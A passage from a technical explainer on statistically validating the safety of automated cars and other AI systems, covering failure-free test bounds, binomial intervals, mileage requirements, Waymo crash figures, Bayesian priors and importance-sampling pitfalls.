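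The paper's example has five conditions with two values each (weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed), which makes 32 categories. In the prior guess, weather and speed depend on road type, and traffic depends on time of day. For instance, adverse weather has a probability of 25% on highways and 37.5% on urban roads. The authors then generated 1,600 scenarios, deliberately favouring harder conditions with weights of 1.4 for adverse weather, 1.3 for urban roads, 1.25 for night, 1.2 for heavy traffic and 1.15 for low speed.

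They report a total variation distance between 0.0011 and 0.0045 and conclude that the suite is highly representative. This seems inconsistent with the weights, which raise the share of urban roads from 40% in the prior guess to 46% in the suite. The published probabilities and weights give a distance of about 0.11 between the suite and the prior guess, more than twenty times the largest reported value.

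This is probably because the calculation used the suite's own 1,600 scenarios as the observations from operation. The paper gives no separate operational counts, and its reported distance grows almost in proportion to the prior strength, as it would if the updated shares were the suite's shares pulled slightly towards the guess. If so, the example measures how weak the prior is compared with 1,600 observations, and the method could still work with an independent sample from operation. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues list the dependence between the two data sets as a problem for future work, since both often come from the same recordings.

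A small distance also doesn't guarantee a similar failure probability, because D ignores how dangerous each category is. The invented suburb and city centre are only 0.08 apart, but the car fails five times as often in the city centre. A suite that matched the suburb but replaced every scenario of a person stepping out with ordinary driving would be 0.0001 away from the suburb.

### Why the distribution changes

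Musa and Ackerman's three models of software failure all assume that the operational profile stays the same. For a taxi service, the profile changes with every new service area and with the seasons, since nights are longer in winter. A log from July in one city is therefore a poor guide to December in another, no matter how many miles it covers.

The system also affects which scenarios it encounters. When a car brakes sharply, the driver behind reacts, and when it leaves large gaps, other drivers are more likely to cut in. Replaying recorded traffic misses this, because the recorded drivers were reacting to a different car. The practitioners who worked with Song and colleagues were moving from fixed scenarios towards tests in which the surrounding traffic responds, but many of their scenarios were still recordings that they couldn't freely modify.

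People may adapt over longer periods as well. Suppose an update halves the invented car's collision rate when a person steps out, but pedestrians learn that the car usually stops and step out three times as often. In the suburb, collisions of this kind would rise from 1.0 to 1.5 per million scenarios, even though the car had improved. Similarly, users of a better language model may give it harder tasks and check its answers less. A distribution measured before release can't include such changes, so engineers have to keep measuring afterward.

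Attackers choose inputs that cause failures. If one prompt in a billion makes a model reveal private data, ordinary users will rarely type it, but an attacker who finds it can send it every day. The prompt's frequency in old logs doesn't predict how often it will appear once an attacker has found it. For attacks, estimating how much effort it takes to find a failure and how many people would try is more useful.

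### Frequencies or coverage of hazards

A frequency distribution defines the failure probability and also directs testing effort to where it helps users. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) criticises methods that search for inputs on which a neural network fails but ignore how likely those inputs are in use. Engineers using such methods may use their budget on unrealistic or very rare cases and barely improve reliability. The paper proposes searching for failures that users are relatively likely to encounter.

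Some frequencies cannot be known before release, and those of rare hazards are usually the least certain. Designed coverage avoids relying on them by having engineers list the hazards and test each one, whatever its share. One method reviewed by Song and colleagues uses the limits of vehicle dynamics to calculate the hardest situations a car could still handle, such as a merge that leaves just enough room to brake. It needs no traffic data, and a failure in one of these situations is informative because the car could have avoided the collision. The practitioners considered the method highly valuable.

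It is also hard to decide when coverage is complete. Twenty conditions with three values each make about 3.5 billion combinations, so testers have to choose which to group or leave out. The practitioners gave one of their two highest ratings to the question of how to argue that testing is complete for end-to-end systems, in which a learned model handles the whole path from sensors to driving. Song and colleagues found 16 papers on how to test such systems, all on generating critical scenarios, and only one on completeness. It remains unclear what the coverage target should be, what level is achievable, and how coverage relates to safety.

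A company that wants to claim a failure probability therefore can't replace frequencies with coverage, but rare hazards would hardly appear in tests chosen by frequency alone. As a compromise, testers using Musa's procedure follow the profile but give extra weight to critical operations. They need to record those weights so that anyone who later estimates the failure probability in operation can correct for them.

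## What a count of test failures can establish

If the invented car passes 500 scenarios drawn at random from the suburb, the Monte Carlo estimate of its failure probability is zero. Testers therefore need an upper bound, the highest failure probability that remains plausible after 500 passes.

### The bound from failure-free tests

If the failure probability is P and the scenarios are independent, the car passes all n tests with probability (1 − P)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of P at which this chance falls to 5%:

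(1 − P)^n = 0.05, so P = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded. The bound for 500 passes is 0.6%, about 1,500 times the car's true suburban rate. If a language model gives no harmful answers to 1,000 prompts drawn from its normal use, the bound is 0.3%, or up to 3,000 harmful answers per million queries.

The 95% means that if testers repeated the whole exercise many times, the bound would be at or above the true P at least 95% of the time. It doesn't mean that P has a 95% probability of lying below the bound in this particular case. To calculate that probability, testers would also need to assume how likely different values of P were before the tests.

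To support the car's suburban failure probability of 3.97 × 10⁻⁶, testers need about 755,000 failure-free scenarios. Only about 75 of these involve a person stepping out. On their own, 75 encounters without a collision give an upper bound of 3.9% on the collision rate in that class, roughly four times the true rate. A car that hit 2% of the people who stepped out would have a 22% chance of completing 75 encounters without a collision. The failure-free run is therefore much stronger evidence for the suburban failure probability than for any claim about pedestrians, and it can't be applied to streets where people step out more often.

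The test is also hard to pass. A car with a failure probability of exactly 3.97 × 10⁻⁶ has only a 5% chance of completing 755,000 scenarios without a failure. A car would need a failure probability about 28 times lower to have a 90% chance.

### When some tests fail

If k of n tests fail, the exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, applies the same reasoning from both sides. Its upper limit U is the failure probability at which k or fewer failures would have a 2.5% chance:

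Σ C(n, i) Uⁱ (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.025, summing over i from 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n tests fail. The lower limit is the failure probability at which k or more failures would have a 2.5% chance, or zero if k is zero. Four collisions in a million suburban scenarios give an interval from 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.0 × 10⁻⁵, so the upper limit is more than nine times the lower one. In the example by Zhao and colleagues, 17 near misses in 500 scenarios give an interval from 2.0% to 5.4%.

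Testers who want only an upper bound use 0.05 instead of 0.025. The table shows how many scenarios they then need to support the suburban figure of 3.97 × 10⁻⁶ for a given number of failures.

| Failures | 95% upper bound | Scenarios needed | Observed failures per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 755,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 1.19 million | 0.84 |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 1.59 million | 1.26 |
| 5 | 10.51/n | 2.65 million | 1.89 |
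| 10 | 16.96/n | 4.27 million | 2.34 |

A good car is more likely to pass a longer test that allows some failures. A car with half the target failure probability has a 22% chance of passing the failure-free test, but about a 77% chance of finishing the 4.27-million-scenario test with ten failures or fewer. Testers have to choose the plan in advance, because the chance of passing a bad car rises above 5% if they keep adding scenarios until the results fit one of the rows.

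### Road deaths and driven miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from the US research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to road deaths. The United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet of automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to do this. At 50% confidence, a level that carmakers sometimes use for components, about 64 million miles would be enough.

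The report also calculates the mileage for more demanding claims, and for injuries and crashes, which are more common than deaths.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, with no events observed | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Better than human drivers, if truly 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

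The mileage in the last row gives the fleet an 80% chance of proving that its death rate is 20% lower. With 5 billion miles, the chance would be only 50%. If the death rate were 5% lower instead of 20%, the fleet would need 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't test-drive enough before release to demonstrate safety in terms of deaths.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such mileages rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection doesn't apply to the 275 million miles, which come from the binomial formula. It also makes little difference to the 5 billion, because that distance implies about 43 deaths, and with that many the exact upper limit is only about 3% above the approximate one. The objection does matter for larger improvements, because if automated cars were 80% safer than human drivers, the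 formula behind the last row would give 177 million miles, which is less than the minimum for a fleet with no deaths.

Waymo's fleet has driven about as far as the failure-free calculation requires. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The total grows by about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Fraga (2026) reports in *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* that it had passed 300 million by late October. At 50 million a quarter, the 11 billion miles in the table would take more than 50 years.

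This mileage doesn't show that Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers, because the 275 million miles have to be free of deaths and Waymo's were not. By late August 2026, its cars had been involved in three fatal collisions, according to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*. In two of them, a human driver hit an empty Waymo from behind, and in the third, a human driver hit a pedestrian, whose body struck a Waymo. Nobody held Waymo responsible for these collisions, but the human death rate also includes crashes that the driver didn't cause. If each collision counts as one death, the fleet would need about 711 million miles to support the claim that its death rate is no higher than the 2013 human rate.

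That calculation is too harsh on Waymo, though, because the two rates count miles differently. When two human drivers collide, the national rate divides the deaths by the mileage of both cars, but when a human driver hits a Waymo, only Waymo's mileage counts. Waymo illustrates the difference with police-reported crashes in 2022, when there were 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles nationally. A fair comparison would use the rate at which vehicles are involved in fatal crashes.

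Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it reports them together with serious injuries. Its figures imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. The exact 95% interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction would be between 85% and 99% if the human figure is right. This is strong evidence of a reduction in severe crashes as a group, but the change in deaths alone could be different.

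The driving conditions also differ. Thomas (2016) pointed out in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply to a reader of the RAND report on a system-safety mailing list, that such mileages apply only "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as human driving. The national death rate covers freeways, country roads and snow, while Waymo's published figures cover only surface streets in cities with hardly any snow. California has barred Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways after a string of incidents, and the company has suspended freeway driving everywhere, according to CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital*.

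Waymo adjusts its human benchmarks for where in each city its cars drive, but not for the time of day, because it lacks hourly mileage for human drivers. An independent analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers over about 50 million miles. But Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits below 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Slower traffic may explain part of the difference in crash severity.

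### Failure rates too low to test

Some systems have target failure rates far below the human death rate on roads. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered systems such as aircraft controls, where the target can be one failure in a billion hours. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets that target would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340 years for a thousand copies running continuously.

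Butler and Finelli argued that engineers cannot avoid such tests by having separate teams write several versions of a program. If two versions each fail in one run out of 100,000, and do so independently, both will fail together in only one run out of ten billion. But establishing independence at such low rates would, they argued, require testing the combined system for just as long. An experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson had found that separately written programs fail on the same inputs more often than independence predicts.

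Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), using Bayesian statistics, which combine a belief held before the tests (the prior) with the results. Someone who starts with no preference among failure rates and then sees T hours without a failure should give the system this chance of running another t hours:

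T/(T + t)

After a thousand hours without a failure, the chance of another thousand is 50%. A favourable prior can act like b extra failure-free hours, which changes the formula to (b + T)/(b + T + t). To have a 50% chance of a million more failure-free hours after a thousand hours of testing, an assessor needs a prior worth 999,000 hours, so the test contributes almost nothing to the conclusion.

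Littlewood and Strigini also examined other evidence, such as the record of similar systems and how well a system was developed, and found none of it strong enough to support the most extreme reliability claims. They didn't rule out systems that reliable, and a system could meet its target even if no one could show that it did.

Large fleets let people measure lower failure rates, but only after release. Showing that a system meets the EU's indicative target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour would take about 30 million hours without a death. At an assumed average speed of 15 mph, Waymo's 271.3 million miles come to about 18 million hours, so a few large fleets could drive enough hours. A target of 10⁻⁹ would take a hundred times as many.

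### Conservative Bayesian inference

An ordinary Bayesian analysis requires a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every range of possible values of P. Engineers can rarely justify a prior in such detail. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial belief, such as "we are 90% sure that P is at most one in a million". The method updates every prior that fits this belief with the test results and reports the lowest resulting confidence.

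Suppose the engineers have confidence c, before testing, that P is at most some small value e, and want to show that P is at most a larger value r. The least favourable prior puts probability c on P being exactly e, the worst value that the belief allows. It puts the remaining 1 − c just above r, where the car is barely unacceptable and therefore most likely to survive the tests despite being unacceptable. After n failure-free scenarios, the confidence that P is at most r is

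c(1 − e)ⁿ / [c(1 − e)ⁿ + (1 − c)(1 − r)ⁿ]

If r is 3.97 × 10⁻⁶ and e is 10⁻⁶ for the invented car, the number of clean scenarios needed for 95% confidence depends heavily on c.

| Confidence before testing that P ≤ 10⁻⁶ | Failure-free scenarios needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 991,000 |
| 80% | 525,000 |
| 90% | 252,000 |
| 95% | 0 |

The engineers need a third of the 755,000 scenarios that the 3/n rule requires if their prior confidence is 90%, but more than 755,000 if it is 50%. The Bayesian result is a degree of belief about this car, while the result from the 3/n rule describes how often a procedure errs.

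Zhao and colleagues say that Bayesian methods can sometimes give sufficient confidence from limited data, and that the conservative version can use prior knowledge while avoiding optimistic bias. But the conservative version is conservative only about what the engineers left unstated. It takes their stated belief as given, so someone who claims 95% confidence at the start needs no tests. If the 90% belief is mistaken and the car's failure probability is twice the acceptable value, the car would have a 14% chance of passing the 252,000 scenarios, compared with 0.25% for the 755,000.

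The prior therefore needs its own evidence, such as formal verification or an earlier version's record. Zhao and colleagues regard choosing suitable priors for automated vehicles, and translating them into beliefs about P, as an open problem that depends on the case.

### Random and scenario-based testing

Testers also run tests to find faults, so they can judge a method by how safe the system is after repairs. Zhao and colleagues adapt a model from software engineering to compare testing on scenarios sampled at random from operation with scenario-based testing, in which testers divide their effort among chosen classes of scenarios.

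The model assumes that the car has one fault, which gives it a failure probability q. If any test triggers the fault, the engineers repair it completely and introduce no new one, so the failure probability drops to zero. If no test triggers it, the failure probability stays at q. After t random tests, the expected failure probability is

q(1 − q)ᵗ

In scenario-based testing, let dᵢ be the chance that a test in class i triggers the fault, and tᵢ the number of tests in that class. The expected failure probability is then

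q(1 − d₁)^t₁ (1 − d₂)^t₂ … (1 − dₙ)^tₙ

If the fault is spread evenly, like a perception error that can occur anywhere, every class has the same detection chance d, and the result is q(1 − d)ᵗ. Scenario-based testing does better only if d is greater than q, that is, if the chosen scenarios trigger the fault more often than ordinary operation does. Dividing the tests among classes doesn't by itself make d greater than q.

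In the other case, which the first section described without the formula, the fault affects only one class. If that class makes up a share w of operation, each test in it has a chance q/w of triggering the fault. With t tests divided equally among n classes, the expected failure probability is

q(1 − q/w)^(t/n) ≈ q e^(−qt/(wn))

Random testing gives about q e^(−qt), which is why the comparison depends on whether w is below or above 1/n. (The paper's last sentence on this case says that scenario-based testing gives the lower value when w is large, but its own inequality gives the higher one.)

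The table applies the model to the invented suburb, with 300 tests and a fault that causes a collision in 1% of the scenarios it affects.

| Where the fault occurs | Before testing | After random testing | After equal division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stepping out | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Ordinary driving | 9.8 × 10⁻³ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.6 × 10⁻³ |
| All classes | 1.0 × 10⁻² | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ |

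Random testing almost never finds the pedestrian fault, but if the fault is in ordinary driving, dividing the tests equally among the classes leaves about seven times as much risk as random testing does. For the fault that affects all classes, engineers could do better than random testing by choosing harder scenarios. If each test had a 2% chance of detecting the fault instead of 1%, the expected failure probability would fall to 2.3 × 10⁻⁵. If they chose badly and the chance were 0.5%, it would be 2.2 × 10⁻³.

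Neither method can therefore be best in general, and testers don't know in advance where the fault is. Real systems also have many faults, and repairs can be incomplete. The model compares the average results of two ways of finding faults and doesn't bound the failure probability of the repaired car.

### Dependence, updates and changing failure rates

The 3/n rule applies only to independent tests. Suppose engineers take 7,550 suburban scenarios and run 100 small variations of each, such as moving a parked car by a few centimetres. If the variations of a scenario always pass or fail together, the 755,000 runs contain only 7,550 independent tests. The upper bound is then 4.0 × 10⁻⁴, a hundred times higher than if all the runs were independent.

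Partial dependence also weakens the bound. A common approximation for groups of m related tests, where any two results in a group have correlation ρ, divides the number of tests by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

If the 755,000 runs come in groups of 100, and results within each group have a correlation of 0.1, they give about as much information as 69,000 independent runs. Real driving also produces groups, because cars in the same city encounter the same storms and roadworks. A thousand answers from a language model to one prompt provide evidence about that prompt but very little about others.

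Software updates raise a different problem, because each version may have its own failure probability. If version j has failure probability Pⱼ and completes nⱼ scenarios, the chance that all versions pass everything is about

e^−(n₁P₁ + n₂P₂ + …)

A record without failures therefore bounds only the average failure probability of the versions, weighted by how much each one drove. Suppose ten versions of the invented car each complete 75,500 scenarios without a failure. The bound on their average is 4.0 × 10⁻⁶, but the bound on the newest version from its own tests is 4.0 × 10⁻⁵. Applying the earlier results to the newest version requires an argument that the update did not raise the failure probability. Waymo pools data from its software releases because splitting the miles would reduce the statistical power of its comparisons, so its crash rates describe the fleet's history rather than the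 current release.

The same formula applies if the software stays the same and the surroundings change. A car whose failure probability is 10⁻⁶ in the first half of testing and 7 × 10⁻⁶ in the second has the same chance of finishing without a failure as a car with a steady 4 × 10⁻⁶. By the end, though, its failure probability is about 75% above the bound. Software reliability growth models are meant to capture such changes by fitting a trend to past failures, usually a falling one as engineers remove faults. Zhao and colleagues warn that these models can't be trusted in advance, especially for highly reliable software, and that they occasionally give seriously wrong predictions even for a system on which they have worked well.

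Repeated attempts can also invalidate the bound. Suppose a company restarts the 755,000-scenario test after every collision and repair, and reports only the run that finishes without a collision. If the repairs leave the failure probability at the limit, each attempt has a 5% chance of finishing cleanly, but ten attempts have a 40% chance of producing at least one clean run. An assessor who sees only the final record can't tell it from a first-time pass, so the company has to report the failed attempts too.

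## Oversampling dangerous scenarios and correcting with weights

Measuring the invented car's suburban failure probability to within about 10% takes roughly 25 million randomly drawn scenarios, nearly all of them uneventful. Importance sampling can reduce this number by oversampling dangerous scenarios and correcting the result with importance weights. In the lecture slides *Monte Carlo*, Owen (2018) writes that the method can make an intractable problem easy but can also give an estimate with infinite variance.

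### The weighted estimate

Let p(x) be the density of the target distribution and q(x) the density of the test distribution. Testers draw N scenarios independently from q and run the system through each. They multiply each failure by its importance weight, w(x) = p(x)/q(x), and average over all N tests:

P̂ = (1/N) [w(x₁)F(x₁) + … + w(x_N)F(x_N)]

If testers draw a scenario a hundred times as often as it occurs in operation, a failure in it counts as a hundredth of a failure. (The same weights can also convert old test results to a new target distribution.)

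The expected value of each term in the sum is

∫ w(x)F(x) q(x) dx = ∫ [p(x)/q(x)] F(x) q(x) dx = ∫ F(x) p(x) dx = P

The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the test is P. Cancelling q(x) is valid only where q(x) is above zero, so the test distribution has to give some probability to every failure that can occur in operation, a requirement called the support condition. Testers may leave out scenarios in which the system never fails, but if they leave out real failures, the estimate omits the probability of those failures. They can't check the condition directly, because they don't know where all the failures are.

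An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any single exercise. Its variance is

(1/N) [∫ F(x) p(x)²/q(x) dx − P²]

The integral is large if some failures are fairly likely in operation but very unlikely in the tests. If both distributions are normal with the same mean, and failures occur at arbitrarily extreme values, the variance is infinite when the standard deviation of the test distribution is less than about 0.71 times that of the target.

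If F(x) is always 0 or 1, the ideal test distribution is

q*(x) = F(x)p(x)/P

The ideal sampling distribution, q*, is the target distribution restricted to failures. Every test drawn from it would fail and have a weight equal to the failure probability P, so a single test would give the exact answer. But writing down q* requires knowing P, so practical methods only approximate q*.

### Changing the class shares

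The simplest test distribution for the invented car changes the shares of the three classes but keeps the mix of scenarios within each class the same. The table shows the expected results of three million tests divided equally among the classes.

| Class | Suburban share | Weight | Expected failures | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 98% | 2.94 | 1 | 2.94 |
| Heavy rain at night | 1.99% | 0.0597 | 100 | 5.97 |
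| Person stepping out | 0.01% | 0.0003 | 10,000 | 3.00 |
| All scenarios | | | 10,101 | 11.91 |

Dividing 11.91 by three million gives 3.97 × 10⁻⁶, the correct suburban figure. Equal division produces about 850 times as many failures as plain sampling, but it hardly improves the precision. It needs 19 million tests to reach a relative error of 10%, and plain sampling needs only about 1.3 times as many. Ordinary driving causes 96% of the variance, because a million tests of it produce one collision on average. The actual number could easily be zero or two, and each collision adds 2.94 to the total.

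The best share of tests for each class is proportional to pᵢ√rᵢ, where pᵢ is the class's share in operation and rᵢ is its conditional failure rate. For the suburb, the best shares are 82.4% ordinary driving, 16.7% heavy rain and 0.8% people stepping out. Testers would then need 9 million tests. They would need about 2.8 times as many with plain sampling. Changing the class shares can't save more than this, because collisions within ordinary driving remain one in a million however many tests the class receives. To save more, testers have to find out which ordinary scenarios lead to collisions and draw those more often.

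### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method finds such scenarios in rounds. It starts with a test distribution that has adjustable parameters, such as the mean of a normal distribution. In each round, testers do the following:

1. They draw scenarios from the current test distribution and run the system.
2. They rank the scenarios by how close the system came to failing and keep a fixed share of the worst, such as a tenth. Once more than that share are failures, they keep all the failures.
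3. They fit the parameters to the scenarios they kept, with each scenario counted according to its importance weight.

The cross-entropy method is named after its fitting step, which minimises the cross-entropy, a measure of mismatch between the ideal distribution and the adjustable one. The importance weights make failures that are likely in operation count more in the fit. Subset simulation also approaches failures in stages, but it estimates a probability for each stage.

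Suppose that whether the invented car collides in ordinary driving depends only on how sharply the car in front brakes. Measured in standard deviations from the average, sharpness follows a normal distribution, and the car collides if it exceeds 4.75, which has a probability of one in a million, as in the running example. If testers keep the sharpest tenth in each round and adjust only the mean, the mean moves from 0 to about 1.8, then 3.3, 4.8 and 4.9. In the final test distribution, 58% of the scenarios end in a collision, and about 540 tests give a relative error of 10%. Plain sampling of ordinary driving would need about 100 million tests for the same precision. The rounds require extra tests, but a few thousand would be enough.

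Real scenarios involve many more quantities. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, simulated a 2-kilometre stretch of the I-80 highway in California, with the tested car among five others. They trained neural networks on recorded traffic to imitate human drivers. Their scenario distribution covered each vehicle's starting position, angle and speed, plus 404 network parameters that determined how the other drivers behaved. They counted an event as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold, such as 0.14 seconds. The cross-entropy method shifted the sampling toward scenarios in which other vehicles boxed in the tested car and those behind it were about 20% faster.

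The paper reports that this method accelerated evaluation by 2 to 20 times, meaning that it produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling. The gain in precision can be very different, as the equal division of classes shows. For a controller that relied mainly on lidar (laser distance sensing), the variance fell by a factor of 2 to 16, depending on the threshold.

The comparison also leaves out the simulations needed to find the test distribution. For the lidar controller, finding it took 100 rounds of 5,000 simulations, and the estimate itself took another 100,000. At the 0.14-second threshold, the estimate from those 100,000 simulations had a standard error of 8.9 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 14.1 × 10⁻⁶ for plain sampling with the same number. Plain sampling with all 600,000 simulations would have had a standard error below 6 × 10⁻⁶. At that threshold, the method would be more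 efficient than plain sampling only if engineers could reuse the test distribution.

For a camera-based controller, the search used only 20 rounds of 1,000 simulations. O'Kelly and colleagues then compared 50,000 weighted tests with 50,000 plain ones. The weighted estimates were 33% to 56% lower at all four thresholds. Most of the differences could be due to chance, and the four comparisons share the same runs, so they aren't independent. But the largest gap is about 2.5 standard errors, and a test distribution that missed some of the dangerous events would produce the same pattern.

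### Test distributions that depend on the state

When a simulation has random disturbances at every time step, the weight of a whole run is a product with one factor per step:

w = [d(x₁|s₁)/q(x₁|s₁)] × [d(x₂|s₂)/q(x₂|s₂)] × … × [d(x_T|s_T)/q(x_T|s_T)]

Here d(x|s) is the probability density of disturbance x in operation when the system is in state s, and q(x|s) is its density in the tests. Small differences between the factors compound over a long run. A hundred factors of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003, while a hundred factors of 1.1 multiply to about 14,000. The variance therefore tends to grow very quickly with the length of the run and the number of disturbances.

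Part of the solution is to disturb the system only where it matters. Delecki and colleagues use a neural network that takes the current state and sets the mean and spread of the next disturbance. For a pendulum balancing upright, the network learns to push in the direction the pendulum already leans. Their algorithm keeps a set of simulated runs and proposes replacements drawn from the current test distribution. It accepts a replacement with a probability that depends on the ratio of the two runs' weights. Near misses count partly as failures, to guide the search before it finds a failure. The network is then trained on the updated set.

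The team compared this algorithm with plain sampling and a cross-entropy method whose disturbances did not depend on the state. The four test problems were the pendulum, a car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk, an aircraft avoiding another aircraft, and an F-16 fighter avoiding the ground. Each trial used 50,000 simulations. The table gives the average error relative to the reference failure probability, and its standard deviation over ten trials.

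| Problem | Failure probability | Time steps | Plain sampling | Cross-entropy | State-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 20 | −39% ± 99% | −54% ± 5% | −4% ± 6% |
| Crosswalk | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 100 | +15% ± 36% | −22% ± 11% | −2% ± 13% |
| Aircraft | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 40 | +30% ± 55% | −18% ± 50% | −5% ± 27% |
| F-16 | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 200 | +39% ± 88% | +63% ± 175% | +6% ± 10% |

The state-dependent method had the smallest average error on every problem. The reference values came from 10 million plain simulations. For the pendulum, these produced about 200 failures, which leaves an uncertainty of about 7% in the reference value, so the method's 4% error there is too small to distinguish from sampling noise. The crosswalk car followed a simple textbook driving rule, and the aircraft problem assumed perfect perception, so the results don't show how the method would perform on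 a full driving system.

### Missed failure modes

The cross-entropy result for the pendulum is more worrying than a large random error, because its ten trials agreed closely but on average gave about half the true failure probability. The pendulum has two failure modes, falling to the left and falling to the right, but the learned test distribution pushed it in only one direction.

Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, had found the same problem even with disturbances that depended on the state. With a single learned test distribution, their estimates were 51% too low, with a standard deviation of only 2%. With two distributions, each specialised in one direction, the estimates were 4% too low on average. The weights were then the target density divided by the average of the two test densities. But a second distribution helps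 only if it finds the mode the first one missed, and testers don't usually know how many modes there are.

This can mislead testers of the invented car. Suppose they run 10,000 suburban tests, all with a person stepping out, because an earlier search found collisions in that situation. Each test has a weight of 0.0001. They can expect about 100 collisions, which gives an estimate of 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ with a standard error of about 10%. The 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, well below the true value of 3.97 × 10⁻⁶, and repeating the tests would give similar results.

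Satisfying the support condition doesn't by itself make the estimate reliable. Suppose the testers draw one test in 10,000 from the other two classes, in their suburban proportions. The estimate is now unbiased, but in about 99.9997% of such exercises the testers would still find no collision in those classes and would estimate roughly 1.0 × 10⁻⁶. In about one exercise in 340,000, a collision there would receive a weight of 9,999 and push the estimate to nearly 1. The average over all exercises is correct only because it includes these rare, absurd estimates.

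Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, found that the cross-entropy method severely underestimated the failure rates of three simulated systems with two failure regions each. Its average estimates were 92% too low for a wheeled robot, 96% too low for a racing car and almost 100% too low for an F-16, with standard deviations below one percentage point. The failures weren't very rare, since the F-16 failed in 0.43% of simulations. The method used 900,000 simulations on average, and the same number of plain simulations would have produced about 3,900 failures and a relative error of under 2%.

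To fix this, they searched in a transformed space. A normalizing flow, a neural network that can run in both directions, maps the simulated outcomes to a simple bell-shaped distribution, in which separate failure regions are easier to reach. This reduced the racing car's error to −4%, but the robot's estimate became 46% too high. The F-16's estimate was still 61% too low, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points.

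### What the usual checks detect

Testers often use the estimated variance of their weighted results to judge whether they have run enough tests. A small estimated variance is necessary for a good estimate, but it isn't sufficient. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) explains that the tests may contain many failures with moderate weights, which can make the estimated variance small even when the estimate is much too low. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) shows that the problem is general. For any chosen tolerance, a check based on the estimated variance is likely to pass by a sample size that depends only on the tolerance, however difficult the estimation problem is.

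Another common measure is the effective sample size. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) gives the usual formula:

ESS = 1/(w̄₁² + w̄₂² + … + w̄_N²)

Here w̄ᵢ is the weight of test i divided by the sum of all the weights. The result is N if all the weights are equal and 1 if a single test has all the weight. *A principled stopping rule for importance sampling* (2021) says this number is a reasonable check on the test distribution but doesn't measure how well testers have estimated the quantity they want.

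A more recent check fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest weights. Its shape parameter, k, is higher when a few extreme weights dominate. *Implicitly Adaptive Importance Sampling* (2019) reports that the check's developers proposed 0.7 as the upper limit for practical use. The check can expose unstable estimates even when the variance is finite in theory. But according to *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015), it uses only observed weights by design, so it can't account for a failure mode that no test has reached.

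The table applies these checks to the 10,000 tests with a person stepping out, and adds two others.

| Check | Result | Does it reveal the missing collisions? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | About 10% of the estimate | No |
| Effective sample size | 10,000, the maximum | No |
| Largest weights | All weights are equal | No |
| Average weight over all tests | 0.0001 instead of 1 | Partly |
| Weights of failures found elsewhere | Infinite for a known collision in rain | Yes, if someone has found one |

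If the tests cover the whole target distribution, the average weight over all tests, including those without a failure, should be close to 1. Here the average shows that the tests cover only 0.01% of suburban driving. It doesn't show whether the other 99.99% contains failures, and the ideal test distribution would have an even lower average weight, equal to P. A low average is therefore a reason to ask what justifies leaving the rest out.

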